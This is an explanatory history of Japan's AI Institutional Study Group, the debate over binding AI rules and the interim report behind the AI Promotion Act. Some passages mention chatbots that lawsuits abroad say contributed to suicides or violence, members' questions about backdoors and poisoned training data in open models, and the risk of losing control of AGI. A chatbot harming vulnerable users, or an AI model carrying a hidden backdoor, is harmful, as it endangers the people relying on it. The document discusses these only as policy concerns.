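# Japan's AI Institutional Study Group and the making of the AI Promotion Act

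## Voluntary guidelines and the 2024 proposal for a binding law

The AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) was a panel of 14 experts that met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025 to consider whether Japan needed a law on AI. Japan's Cabinet Office served as its secretariat. The group and its parent body, the AI Strategy Council (the government's senior panel of outside AI experts), published an interim report (*中間とりまとめ*) that led to the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. The Act creates a planning body under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harms, but it carries no penalties, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers points out in *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation", 2026).

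When the panel first met, Japan had plenty of guidance on AI but no statute about it. Lawyers call guidance, standards and codes that firms follow voluntarily soft law, and binding legislation hard law. Some hard law did apply to AI indirectly. The penal code and the data protection act apply whether or not anyone used AI, and companies need the health minister's approval to sell high-risk medical devices that contain AI. But Japan had no law aimed at large or high-risk AI as such, of the kind then taking shape in the EU and the United States. The government's AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム), a group of officials under a deputy chief cabinet secretary, made this assessment in its May 2024 paper *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On the approach to AI legal systems").

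Under co-regulation, which falls between soft and hard law, the law sets general duties, industry writes the detailed rules, and the state monitors compliance. *Publishing of a working draft of a Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI* (2024), from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the research arm of a Tokyo law firm, describes it as the government defining what to do and the private sector determining how. In European product safety, for example, the law sets only general requirements, standards bodies write the technical specifications, and manufacturers can use those specifications to earn the CE mark that lets a product onto the market.

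### The guidelines, the Hiroshima process and the safety institute

Japan's main piece of soft law on AI is the AI Guidelines for Business. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued them in April 2024, merging three older sets of guidance, and published the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026. The guidelines distinguish between developers, who build and train AI systems, providers, who put those systems into products and services, and business users, who use them in their business. A company can hold more than one role. In 飯野 (2024), *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* ("On the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0"), METI official Yusuke Iino gives the example of a convenience store chain with cashierless shops. One firm develops the image-recognition system, the chain provides it, and the individual shops are the business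 users. The guidelines do not cover the shops' customers.

Ten principles apply to every role, among them safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and businesses that handle the most advanced systems get a further list. None of it binds anyone. The two ministries gave their reasons in the preface, which they kept in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2025):

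- Japan looks to AI to make up for a shrinking, ageing workforce.
- Legislation lags behind the technology.
- Rules that spell out detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

In place of a sanction there is a warning that a business whose precautions strike society as inadequate may lose opportunities.

These reasons are less decisive than they look. The first is a reason to want AI in use, and it counts against binding rules only if they would slow adoption. The other two count against a detailed statute, but much less against a short one that states broad duties and leaves the detail to people who can revise it quickly. The February 2024 proposal took roughly this approach.

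The additional list for advanced systems comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency after the Hiroshima summit of May 2023. In October 2023 the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers are to assess and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their systems against intruders, and help people recognise AI-generated content. In December the G7 extended the principles to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use.

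The code is also voluntary. As a check on it, the G7 agreed in December 2024 that developers would fill in a questionnaire and the OECD would publish their answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had answered, nine of them Japanese, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Each G7 country could decide whether to put the principles into law, and Japan put them into its guidelines instead.

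The safety institute behind that factsheet (Japan AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also deals with software security. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) names Akiko Murakami, who came from the insurer Sompo Japan, as director, and describes the institute's task as examining methods for evaluating AI safety. The institute has since written guides on what to evaluate and on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It belongs to no single ministry. An organisation chart from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) shows twelve ministries and agencies and five other organisations around it, with a council led by the Cabinet Office reviewing policy. The institute was a technical body, not a regulator, but a proposal to make it part of a regulatory system appeared within two days of its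 opening.

### The outline of a "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI"

On 16 February 2024 five volunteers presented an outline of a binding law to the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). They were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura (殿村), Atsushi Okada (岡田), Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. Three of them later took part in the study group's meetings. Their slides, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"), carry the name of a working group within the project team, but the text was a private proposal and never a party bill. Press coverage that month made the plan sound further along. In *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, the Reuters reporters Sugiyama and Komiya relayed a Nikkei report that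 the project team would draft rules with penalties for firms such as OpenAI and press for a law within the year.

The five started from what other governments were doing. The EU had agreed on the substance of its AI Act in December 2023. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 was leading to reporting requirements for the largest models, and China had had binding rules for generative AI services since August 2023. Japan would soon be the only one of the four without binding law for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The outline contains two scenarios of what might follow.

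In one scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers services in Japan that run on its own frontier model. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data, security or handling of information, so it cannot assess the risk. The other scenario concerns the American and European developers that do follow the process. They normally give the Japanese government some information voluntarily, but when something goes wrong, they respond first to the Western regulators who can compel answers. The Japanese government learns less than those regulators, and learns it later, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

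The second scenario makes the better case for a statute, although it assumes that the Western regulators have binding powers. A legal duty to answer the Japanese government would give a developer with customers and staff in Japan a reason not to deal with that government last. Against an uncooperative company with no presence in the country, a Japanese law would help only as far as Japan could enforce it, and enforcement was the least developed part of the outline.

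The proposed mechanism begins with designation. The state would name the developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes as "specified AI foundation model developers". (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that other products build on.) According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the drafters did not mean to catch small models or startups. A designated developer would then have to put arrangements in place for seven things:

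1. testing by the company and by outsiders, such as red teaming, for AI in especially high-risk areas
2. sharing information about risks with other companies and the government
3. investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
4. having third parties find and report vulnerabilities
5. telling users when generative AI is in use
6. publishing what the AI can do and where its limits lie
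7. promoting research on the risks of AI to society

Tonomura and colleagues took the list from voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government in 2023, and printed the two side by side. They dropped only the last of the eight American commitments, a promise to build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges. The large American developers would therefore have had little new to promise, but a government could have enforced their commitments.

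The statute would have stated the seven duties only in general terms. Individual companies or trade associations would have written and published standards or codes of conduct setting out the details, such as how often and how thoroughly to red-team a model. For this approach, the drafters pointed to the European system of product standards and to a Japanese law on the transparency of digital platforms, which they cited as an existing example of co-regulation.

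Under the proposal, developers would also report regularly on their compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as Japan AISI. The state would review the reports, consulting outside parties if it wished, and publish its assessment. In some cases it would demand corrections. If a developer neglected its duties, or an incident occurred, officials could require further reports and inspect the developer's premises.

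The last enforcement step was fines or criminal penalties, but the slides are slightly inconsistent about what would trigger them. The detailed slide lists breaches of the reporting duty or of an order, while the one-page summary lists breaches of "duties and orders". On the narrower reading, which Atsumi & Sakai shared, a developer that did too little testing but reported this would face no fine until it defied an order. The scheme would not have let the state ban a model because of its capabilities.

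Much was still open, and the drafters marked the gaps themselves. They had not settled:

- how to measure scale and purpose
- whether the state would designate developers on its own initiative or wait for them to register, and what would happen to one that failed to register
- whether the law would reach only models in use for services offered in Japan
- whether developers' reports would become public
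- how large the fines would be, and which conduct would be criminal

A comparison table lists the EU's maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Its entry for Japan is, in effect, "to be considered".

The proposal set no size threshold, and until Japan chose one, nobody could say whether the law would apply to the companies it was aimed at. Size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU attached its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, while the American order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The AI Strategy Team gave a reputed figure of 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, which would put it above the EU threshold but below the American one.

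### How the party and the government took it up

The LDP's project team responded within two months with a white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* ("AI White Paper 2024: new strategy for Stage II"), dated 11 April 2024. Its main goal was to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. The team wanted voluntary action under the guidelines to remain the basis of governance, but it recommended that the government draw on the outline's ideas to establish a "minimum necessary" legal framework for models with extremely large risks.

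The party endorsed some kind of binding law, at least on paper, but it is hard to tell how firmly. In the opening chapter the team speaks only of considering hard law, while in the chapter on safety it calls legal duties on safety and transparency necessary. The team also left the government to decide which models the law would cover and what it would require, taking developments abroad into account. The seven duties, the inspections and the penalties appear only in an annex, which reproduces the outline's one-page summary.

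The government's own paper followed in May. The Cabinet Office had been surveying AI use and foreign rules since November 2023, after critics questioned whether self-regulation could reduce risk enough and suggested that healthy competition might require regulation. In the paper, the AI Strategy Team divided AI businesses by role and risk. The team argued that low-risk developers, many of them startups and researchers, should stay under soft law. Any new rules for high-risk providers and users in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars should be added to existing sectoral laws.

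For the remaining group, developers of high-impact, high-risk AI such as, most notably, large foundation models, the team proposed that Japan consider whether it needed a law to supplement the guidelines. If it did, the team said, the law should be a form of co-regulation. It should set the basic duties on handling risk and providing information, and leave the details to guidelines and standards that government and industry would write together in a specialist body such as Japan AISI. The law should also cover foreign companies that serve Japan. It should not use size alone to decide which models to cover, since a model's size may stop being a good indicator of its performance.

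The later proposal clearly resembled the February outline, but it based developers' duties on the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct instead of the American commitments the volunteers had used. Japan AISI, which was only to receive reports under the outline, would now help write the rules, a job the volunteers had given to industry. The proposal also dropped designation, inspections and fines for developers, replacing them with a remark that the government should study effective responses to companies that ignore the rules.

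In another part of the paper, on AI that people are likely to misuse, the team still proposed something closer to enforcement. It wanted the authorities to investigate harms, publish their findings and warn the public, and it reported calls for corrective orders and for naming the companies involved. The team modeled this on a scheme for software vulnerabilities that the Information-technology Promotion Agency already ran.

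The team also set out the case for and against hard law, without taking a side. Rules for high-risk AI might make people more confident about using it. They would also cost companies money and could deter some of them, and governments have trouble enforcing rules online against developers that ignore them. This last objection applies directly to the volunteers' scenario of the unknown foreign model. The team also worried about regulatory capture, because officials who cannot see how the technology works may come to depend on the firms they supervise. It wanted experts inside bodies like Japan AISI whether or not a law was passed.

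When the AI Strategy Council discussed the paper on 22 May 2024, none of the members present, including Okada, objected. The minutes, AI戦略会議 (2024), do not name the speakers, but one member said much of the likely criticism came from vagueness, because people were arguing about "high risk" without agreeing on what it meant or what sort of regulation would suit it. Another thought it wrong to leave companies in a legal grey area. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the AI Strategy Team, closed the meeting by promising to keep examining the right system with academics, businesses and users. In July the government created the study group for that purpose.

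## The study group's members, hearings and disagreements, July to December 2024

The AI Strategy Council created the study group on 19 July 2024. Council members approved the founding document by circulation, without changes, according to 内閣府's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), the Cabinet Office's summary of the council's tenth meeting. The document placed the group under the council and gave it one task, to consider what system of rules Japan should have for AI, building on the government's May paper. That wording left open whether Japan needed a new statute.

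The group met in private. Its chair had to publish the substance of the discussions but could hold back anything he thought unsuitable. The published summaries list everyone present and name the outside speakers alongside their remarks, but they give the members' comments without names. Individual members' opinions are identifiable only in the papers that some of them submitted under their own names.

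Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the group and the council above it. The acting chair was Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI. The other twelve members were:

- from law, the professors Naoto Ikegai and Susumu Hirano and the practising lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka
- from industry bodies, Ryutaro Okada of the Japan Deep Learning Association, Koichiro Okamoto of a software industry association and Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren
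- from companies, Yuri Nakao, an AI researcher at Fujitsu, and Mihoko Matsubara, a cybersecurity strategist at the telecoms group NTT
- from policy research and international cooperation, Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University and Yuko Harayama, who ran the Tokyo support centre of the Global Partnership on AI
- from a national association of consumer advisers, Yuka Kakinuma

Ikegai and Tonomura had helped write the February outline of a binding law. A third author, Atsushi Okada, attended as a member of the parent council. Industry was well represented too. Matsuo also chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, which had 45 full member companies. Kakinuma was the only consumer representative, and she was absent on 12 September, when Google, Microsoft and Meta gave evidence.

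Prime Minister Fumio Kishida came to the first meeting, on 2 August, and laid down four principles. They appear in 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the summary of that joint meeting with the council:

1. Manage risk and promote innovation together, with the guidelines as the base and further measures matched to the size of the risk.
2. Make the system flexible enough to keep up with technology and business.
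3. Make it work alongside other countries' rules, and follow international guidelines.
4. Have the government itself buy and use AI properly.

Kishida kept the guidelines as the base, which made a comprehensive law on the European model unlikely but still allowed for a narrower law to supplement them.

### The argument for regulating uses

Three hearings followed, on 23 August, 10 September and 12 September. Most of the companies wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The education company Benesse had released an AI helper for children's summer projects. In its slides for the August hearing, it called for existing law fitted to each business, standards for evaluating the technology, and consistency with other countries.

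Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, gave the fullest version of this argument on 10 September. He said that nobody can judge a risk without knowing how the AI is used, and that Japanese companies were mostly installing language models for specific jobs, so sectoral laws, existing general laws and guidelines would be enough. He thought people believed Japan had no AI regulation only because ministries had never spelled out how existing laws apply to AI. American agencies publish such guidance, and Japanese ones could do the same.

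A member asked Furukawa whether developers of general-purpose AI should at least disclose how they red-team their models. According to the summary of that hearing, 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), he replied that this would be pointless until testers agreed on methods and data sets, because nobody could compare the results. He added that large companies such as OpenAI had the know-how, and smaller ones could not match it. Japan AISI was responsible for developing common test methods, which would remove much of his objection.

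Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models and industrial AI, based its argument more on reputation. Its speaker argued that developers take care because a scandal would hurt them, and that corporate customers avoid unethical services for the same reason, so the market removes bad products. The speaker said the government should legislate only where the market fails to do this, and should first establish that Japan has a problem that needs a law. The speaker also opposed starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, saying that a country that falls behind in AI cannot catch up.

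Reputation does little to restrain a company that few people have heard of, and nothing to restrain a fraudster. One member replied that important matters sometimes need hard law or enforcement of existing law. The company's point about foreign developers is stronger. Its speaker said that frontier-model rules exist largely for national security, and that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan security information even if Japanese law required it.

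NTT proposed that the government first rely on soft law, collect cases of harm, and then write hard law against the conduct that had caused the harm. It argued that the law should list what it forbids, because a list of what it permits would in practice restrict everything else. Members asked how the government would learn about harms that nobody had made public, and NTT's speaker suggested collecting cases from rights holders through digital platforms. One member later called gathering cases the hardest part of any approach. NTT's proposal depends on the government being able to find out what went wrong, which is an argument for giving it some power to investigate.

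Google's Eunice Huang recommended a hub-and-spoke model, in which each sector's regulator would apply the laws it knows and a central body would collect what regulators and companies learn, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology does in the United States. New rules would cover only what existing laws did not. The parcel company Yamato Transport regarded excessive regulation as a risk in itself, and its speaker said that existing transport law needed reworking before the company could use AI freely.

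Keidanren's members held similar views. In a survey that the federation ran from 30 August to 11 September, they wanted to limit hard law to risks that existing law could not cover, and to let industry write the detailed rules. Developers gave 27 per cent of the answers, and providers and users gave 35 per cent each. Naganuma, who summarised the survey in a paper for the December meeting, noted that this was not a formal Keidanren position.

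This evidence was biased, because the companies that came had governance teams and reputations to protect. On 10 September a member said that the industrial point of view was becoming clear but that the general public's was still missing. Two days later, another said that the group had been collecting examples of responsible development and use, and should also find out about harm from irresponsible people.

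### The argument for some binding duties

Microsoft proposed the most extensive regulation of any of the companies. Its speaker divided AI into applications, models and infrastructure, according to 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the summary of the 12 September hearing. Applications would stay under existing law, while developers of very high-risk models would have to notify the government. Because some developers would fail to do so, operators of computing infrastructure would need a licence, and would have to identify highly capable models and confirm that their developers had notified the government.

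Licensing would partly address the problem of uncooperative foreign developers, because Japan can regulate data centres on its own soil. It would not cover models trained and run abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules, and Microsoft asked for global consistency. Microsoft sells cloud computing itself, and licensing would probably burden a large operator like Microsoft less than a small one.

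The members who suggested binding duties were cautious about regulation. On 2 August one said that any new law should be restrained for now, but proposed requiring model developers to report regularly on how they manage risk and to report serious incidents separately. The state would monitor the developers continuously, while providers and users would stay under sectoral laws, standards and the guidelines.

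Another comment from that day opens with the same call for restraint. The member had explained the guidelines to foreign companies, who turned to other subjects once they heard there was no penalty. The member thought the major developers complied anyway, but that Japan should consider requiring companies to provide information. The member also thought conscientious firms needed some reward, such as certification or subsidies.

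That is one person's experience, but it bears directly on Preferred Networks' objection. Both points can be true, since foreign companies may ignore rules that carry no penalties and also refuse to hand over security secrets when required by law. Companies would have to disclose much less in a report on risk management, so the objection does not rule out that more modest proposal. A third comment favoured a small, flexible legal base that would let the government monitor foreign companies and act quickly enough in an emergency.

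In her written opinion of 2 August, Kudo warned that if such a law defined large models in detail, it could soon become ineffective, so the government might put the details into orders and technical standards instead. But the statute would still have to be specific enough to guide whoever wrote those details and to keep the administration democratically accountable. This is a difficulty for co-regulation, because parliament leaves whatever it does not specify to officials and the companies they consult.

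Hiroki Takamura, who spoke for the Japanese committee on international AI standards, said on 10 September that the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write specifications that fit the AI Act. Japan led almost 30 per cent of the 67 international projects in the field, but had no comparable link between its own rules and the standards. Takamura suggested that Japan discuss whether it needed an equivalent body.

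Public procurement offered a way to influence companies without regulating them. In her December slides, Kudo put it at 10 to 15 per cent of GDP in OECD countries. The conditions in government tenders can become a benchmark for suppliers. She described how Canada requires its agencies to rate the impact of automated decision systems on a four-level scale, apply stronger safeguards at the higher levels, and publish the results. She thought Japan still needed rules for specific government uses and for incidents.

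### Open models, liability and compute thresholds

Meta argued for open models, which it defined as models that a developer releases responsibly, along with their weights. Its speaker said that outside researchers find flaws faster than one company can, and that if a provider misuses a model and causes harm, the law should not shift liability to the developer. Members asked about hidden backdoors and poisoned training data. Meta answered that most contributors want to block abuse, and that it pays rewards for reported vulnerabilities and tests its models repeatedly before release.

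The members' closing comments were more guarded. One agreed that the law should not burden open models unnecessarily, but thought an exemption could become a loophole and would be unfair to companies with closed models.

The group repeatedly discussed responsibility along the chain from developer to user. Google argued that whoever understands a risk best should bear responsibility for it. It said developers should describe known risks and explain how to use a model, while the companies that deploy it should handle incident reports because they are in contact with users. A member suggested that liability rules would give companies a flexible incentive to prevent large harms. Such rules work only if victims can prove their case, and Hirano warned in a December memorandum that the opacity of AI systems makes this hard.

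The dispute over compute thresholds (limits set by training computation) was partly about their purpose. Microsoft wanted a threshold because the United States and Europe already used compute as a measure, and because an infrastructure operator can see that a customer has crossed the limit without inspecting the model. Two days earlier, Preferred Networks had argued that size was the wrong measure because data quality was coming to matter more than model size. Members worried that developers might stay just below the limit, and one had already urged caution about such figures on 2 August.

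Microsoft conceded that the trend towards small models might make compute a poor measure in future. Its case for using compute is still reasonable for a duty to notify, where a mistake means some paperwork for a developer, but much weaker for heavy safety obligations, which could fall on a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

### Hiring, fraud, cyberattacks and AGI

Hirano was most worried about harm from software that scores job applicants, which a compute threshold would not address. His memorandum also covers scoring systems that claim to read character or emotion from a face or voice, which he considered scientifically unfounded. He cited the Rikunabi case, in which a Japanese job site predicted how likely students were to turn down offers. The vendors of such tools work for employers and have little reason to protect applicants.

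Hirano wanted the government to check whether employers complied with existing equality law. He also wanted it to consider:

- plain explanations for decisions that shape a person's life
- independent audits with published results
- rights to opt out of an AI assessment and to contest it

For most of these, Hirano noted that current law might be insufficient. He was sceptical of easier remedies. Self-audits may only give false assurance, and critics of hiring AI say that asking for consent, or leaving the final decision to a human, merely legitimises an improper tool. The approach that ABEJA and Google favoured suits hiring well in principle, because the risk comes from how the AI is used. But it protects applicants only if ministries enforce the law, and Hirano doubted that employers were following even the existing rules.

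One member reported many complaints about fake shopping sites and about investment scams advertised on social media with the help of AI. Others replied that fraud could be committed without AI and that a rule covering all text-generating systems would be far too broad. In his paper for the December meeting, Fukuoka went through twelve problem areas and found no current government response in four of them: false statements by chatbots, the creation of malware, security, and weapons. No statute specifically protected a person's face or voice from imitation, so victims had to rely on case law.

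The members discussed cyberattacks partly as a reason to use more AI. One mentioned a man without an IT background whom police had arrested in May 2024 on suspicion of making ransomware with generative AI. The same member cited IBM's experience that AI could write a practice phishing email in five minutes, compared with sixteen hours for people, and concluded that understaffed defenders needed AI too.

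In his slides for 23 August, Kentaro Torisawa of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology argued that only generative AI could counter the volume of content that generative AI can produce. His institute estimated that about a tenth of the rescue requests posted on X after the Noto earthquake were fake. He was referring to systems whose developers and operators nobody can identify, which a reporting duty would not reach.

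Participants disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, mainly over timing. Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University, thought AGI had not arrived but that Japan should prepare for it, as other governments were doing. Google's Huang said there was no agreement on what would count as AGI and recommended research into what models can do. Hirano wanted the government at least to track progress regularly, and raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear material. Another member suggested addressing unpredictable risks through a review clause or a law with an expiry date. Japan's data protection law, for example, comes up for review every three years.

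### The draft of 26 December

Matsuo had planned an interim report for the autumn. On 30 September, 藤井 and 角田 (2024), two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, wrote in *NIALSにおける「AIラウンドテーブル」の概要報告* ("Report on the NIALS AI roundtable") that they still expected it in the autumn. But the group did not meet for fifteen weeks after 12 September, and during that time Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as prime minister.

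When the members reconvened at 8:30 on 26 December, officials presented a complete draft. The summaries do not record how officials and members had settled the text. Some members had apparently prepared for an earlier meeting, since Hirano's footnotes show he last checked his web sources in September. Officials were already working on legislation that same month, when a Cabinet Office briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, outlined the bill.

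The draft recommended a law that would strengthen central coordination and let the government investigate serious incidents. Members had an hour to discuss it. 内閣府's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the summary of the meeting, records much more approval than dissent. One member called the draft the best starting point for legislation, and Japanese in a good sense. Several cared more about how the government would run the system than about whether it was hard or soft law. Others wanted any duties on companies to be clear and limited, and expected many questions about how much information companies would have to disclose.

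One member defended the absence of penalties, arguing that including them in a first law would get people caught up in the exact content of each duty. The member said a flexible law suited the pace of AI better for now, and the government could consider the next stage once it had some experience. This is reasonable, because a penalty requires a precise offence, and the group had not agreed which models to cover or what to demand of their developers. But the foreign companies that lost interest in guidelines without penalties might also lose interest in a law without them. Another member implied otherwise, saying that the mere existence of hard law had a large effect on foreign businesses.

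Some members also warned about AI's risks. One wanted government investigations to expose improper uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Another pointed to lawsuits abroad over whether chatbots had caused suicides or violence. A third expected AI to look completely different in three years, with risks the law might not cover.

The meeting ended at 9:30. Half an hour later, the group and the council met at the prime minister's office, according to the summary of that session, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). They adopted the draft, and Ishiba called for a bill to go to parliament soon, as the news agency Jiji reported that afternoon.

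## The interim report and the drafting of the bill, December 2024 to February 2025

The interim report was based on the claim that Japan had fallen behind in using AI partly because people did not feel safe with it, so better safeguards would also increase use. The council and the study group cited a government white paper that put the share of people in Japan using generative AI at 9.1 per cent, against 46.3 per cent in the United States and 56.3 per cent in China. Among companies, the Japanese figure was 46.8 per cent, compared with more than 84 per cent in both other countries.

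The interim report relied on a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries as evidence of distrust. Only 13 per cent of the Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. About 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan in the middle of the group. In a separate survey of 4,000 people in Japan, 66 per cent wanted the government to strengthen the law against misuse of AI and crimes committed with it.

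None of this shows that distrust causes low use. Officials cited a more relevant poll in a Cabinet Office briefing of January 2025. About 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more worry than hope. But people may stop worrying once they have tried AI, or optimists may be more likely to try it. The officials also blamed low use on poor understanding of what AI is useful for, which is a stronger reason for training than for a law.

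### Existing laws first

The group assumed that existing laws dealt with most of the harm from AI. A table in the report lists 14 risks and the main statutes that apply to each. For example, courts can use the penal code against deepfakes, and vehicle and product liability law covers a self-driving car that malfunctions. The final version also mentions real criminal cases, including one in which someone put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic videos. Ministries would continue to handle medical devices, vehicles and infrastructure under their own laws, and would consider new rules only if the existing ones did not cover a new risk.

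The final table lists no law for one risk, that of people losing control of artificial general intelligence. The December draft also listed none for harm from people's relationships with AI, such as the suicide of someone absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. Officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention after a member of the public suggested it, but that act is a framework for public policy on prevention and sets no rules for chatbots, so the gap remains in practice. The electronics industry association JEITA had proposed that any new law concentrate on these two risks.

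The group saw a law without penalties as an option between penalties and voluntary guidelines. It argued that such a law still has some effect on Japanese and foreign companies because it states their duties. It concluded that the government should respect companies' autonomy and impose legal restrictions only where it cannot expect voluntary effort.

The group also wrote that Japanese companies are generally thought to be keen to obey the law, so a new rule might make them hesitate more than necessary over new research and services. It offered no evidence for this. JEITA objected that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies were the wrong starting point.

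If Japanese companies are as careful as claimed, a law that states duties without penalties may well be enough for them, even if it is not enough for foreign developers. The group wanted the law to cover foreign companies explicitly, partly so that Japanese companies would not be at a disadvantage, and suggested that officials could approach the foreign companies through their Japanese branches.

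### What the group wanted in the law

The group recommended legislation for four purposes:

- a central body to lead AI policy across the ministries, with clear authority to ask them for cooperation
- a national strategy or basic plan, which that body would draw up
- government guidance that follows the Hiroshima principles and that companies would apply voluntarily
- surveys of how companies develop and use AI, and investigations of serious incidents, with the cooperation of companies in Japan and abroad

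Officials would investigate when AI had seriously harmed people's rights or interests, or when they detected that it probably would. They would look for the cause, give the companies guidance or advice if necessary, and tell the public what they had learned. The group did not define a serious incident. It expected officials to judge seriousness from the cases they accumulated, and it wanted safeguards against arbitrary use of the power.

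The English translation makes it easy to misread how far companies would have to cooperate. The Japanese text uses the same verb, *motomeru* (to ask for or seek), for both surveys and incident investigations. *Interim Report (Tentative)* (AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group, 2024), the government's provisional translation of the draft, translates it as "ask for" in one passage and "require" in the other. The group proposed no penalty for refusing, so "ask for" is closer to what companies would have faced.

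The government would also set an example by using AI itself, with guidelines for buying it. The group was more cautious about government use, citing American failures such as an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly accused about 20,000 residents of fraud, with an error rate of 93 per cent over two years. It advised against automatically accepting AI output in decisions that seriously affect people's rights.

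The larger ambition was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, with a legal system that other countries would copy. One member told the December meeting that a "Japanese model", different from the EU's comprehensive regulation, would also attract AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. NAFCA, which represents people who work in anime, objected that other countries were regulating to protect their citizens' rights while Japan was giving its citizens' rights away.

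### Safety without new obligations

The group's main safety measure was sharing information along the supply chain. A developer may train and adjust a model, then hand it to a provider who trains it further before offering a service. That training changes the system's abilities, so the developer's risk assessment may no longer hold. The provider and the user also may not know what the developer did about the risks. The group therefore wanted developers to inform providers, and providers to inform users, but only as far as was truly necessary, because the details are often trade secrets. This leaves much to the developer's judgment, since providers can't easily ask about risks they don't know about.

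The group relied on companies that understood the risks to test their own AI systems, using expert teams and evaluation tools. If a useful form of third-party certification emerged, buyers could use it to identify safer products, and the government could reward certified companies. The group distinguished certifying an AI system from certifying how an organisation manages AI. It also suggested different levels of certification for different uses and a scheme for approving the certifiers, but left the criteria for later.

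The group gave Japan AISI a supporting role, describing it as a hub for knowledge about AI safety. It expected the institute to continue its research, analysis and work on evaluation guides, and to assist the new central body. The institute would have no authority to demand access to a model or delay a release.

The report also contains a short passage on systemic risk, meaning a failure that spreads from one system to others. The group wrote that many linked AI systems might support society in the future, and that unexpected behaviour by the whole set could cause widespread disruption. It said only that it was important to deal with this appropriately. Meta asked for a definition grounded in scientific research.

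The group named two dangers to national security: the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its use in cyberattacks. It left both to the ministries responsible for security. Those ministries may be the right place for secret work, but they would need to know what the most capable models can do. Developers would hold most of that information, and the group gave nobody the power to compel them to share it.

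The interim report did not propose mandatory testing of frontier models, a register of their developers, a duty to report incidents, or regulatory powers for Japan AISI. The group also did not choose a compute threshold, saying that the government needed to study which features of a model should count. *Overviews of Interim Report*, the official English summary by the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group, said that the government should keep reviewing the legal system for future risks once the proposed measures were in place.

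### The public consultation

Officials invited comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and organisations. The secretariat's summary shows that the two groups wanted very different things.

Many individuals wanted binding rules with penalties. They complained about deepfake pornography and developers who train models on creative work without permission, and called for compulsory disclosure of training data and labelling of AI-generated content. Some wanted rights holders on the panel, or at least among its witnesses. Others thought that, with the public so anxious, the government should try to make Japan the country where people worry least about generative AI, not the one where it is easiest to develop.

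Companies mostly worried about how much the government would ask them to reveal. Amazon wanted the government to request information only about specific risks, and no more than the purpose of the request required. Microsoft wanted any reporting duty to cover confirmed accidents only, not near misses. NTT Data thought officials should ask for information under a law only when a serious problem had occurred or was likely, and otherwise rely on guidelines. Salesforce said that when something goes wrong, no single company in the chain may have enough information to find the cause.

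Businesses disagreed, however. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies would weigh the penalties against the profits and move into legal grey areas, and it asked for consistent regulation of companies inside and outside Japan. SoftBank and NAFCA wanted work on certification to start quickly. Amazon and Microsoft said, in effect, that auditors had no mature standards to apply, and the legal services company Bengo4.com opposed a certification scheme. The newspaper publishers' association, like many of the individuals, asked for a duty to disclose training data.

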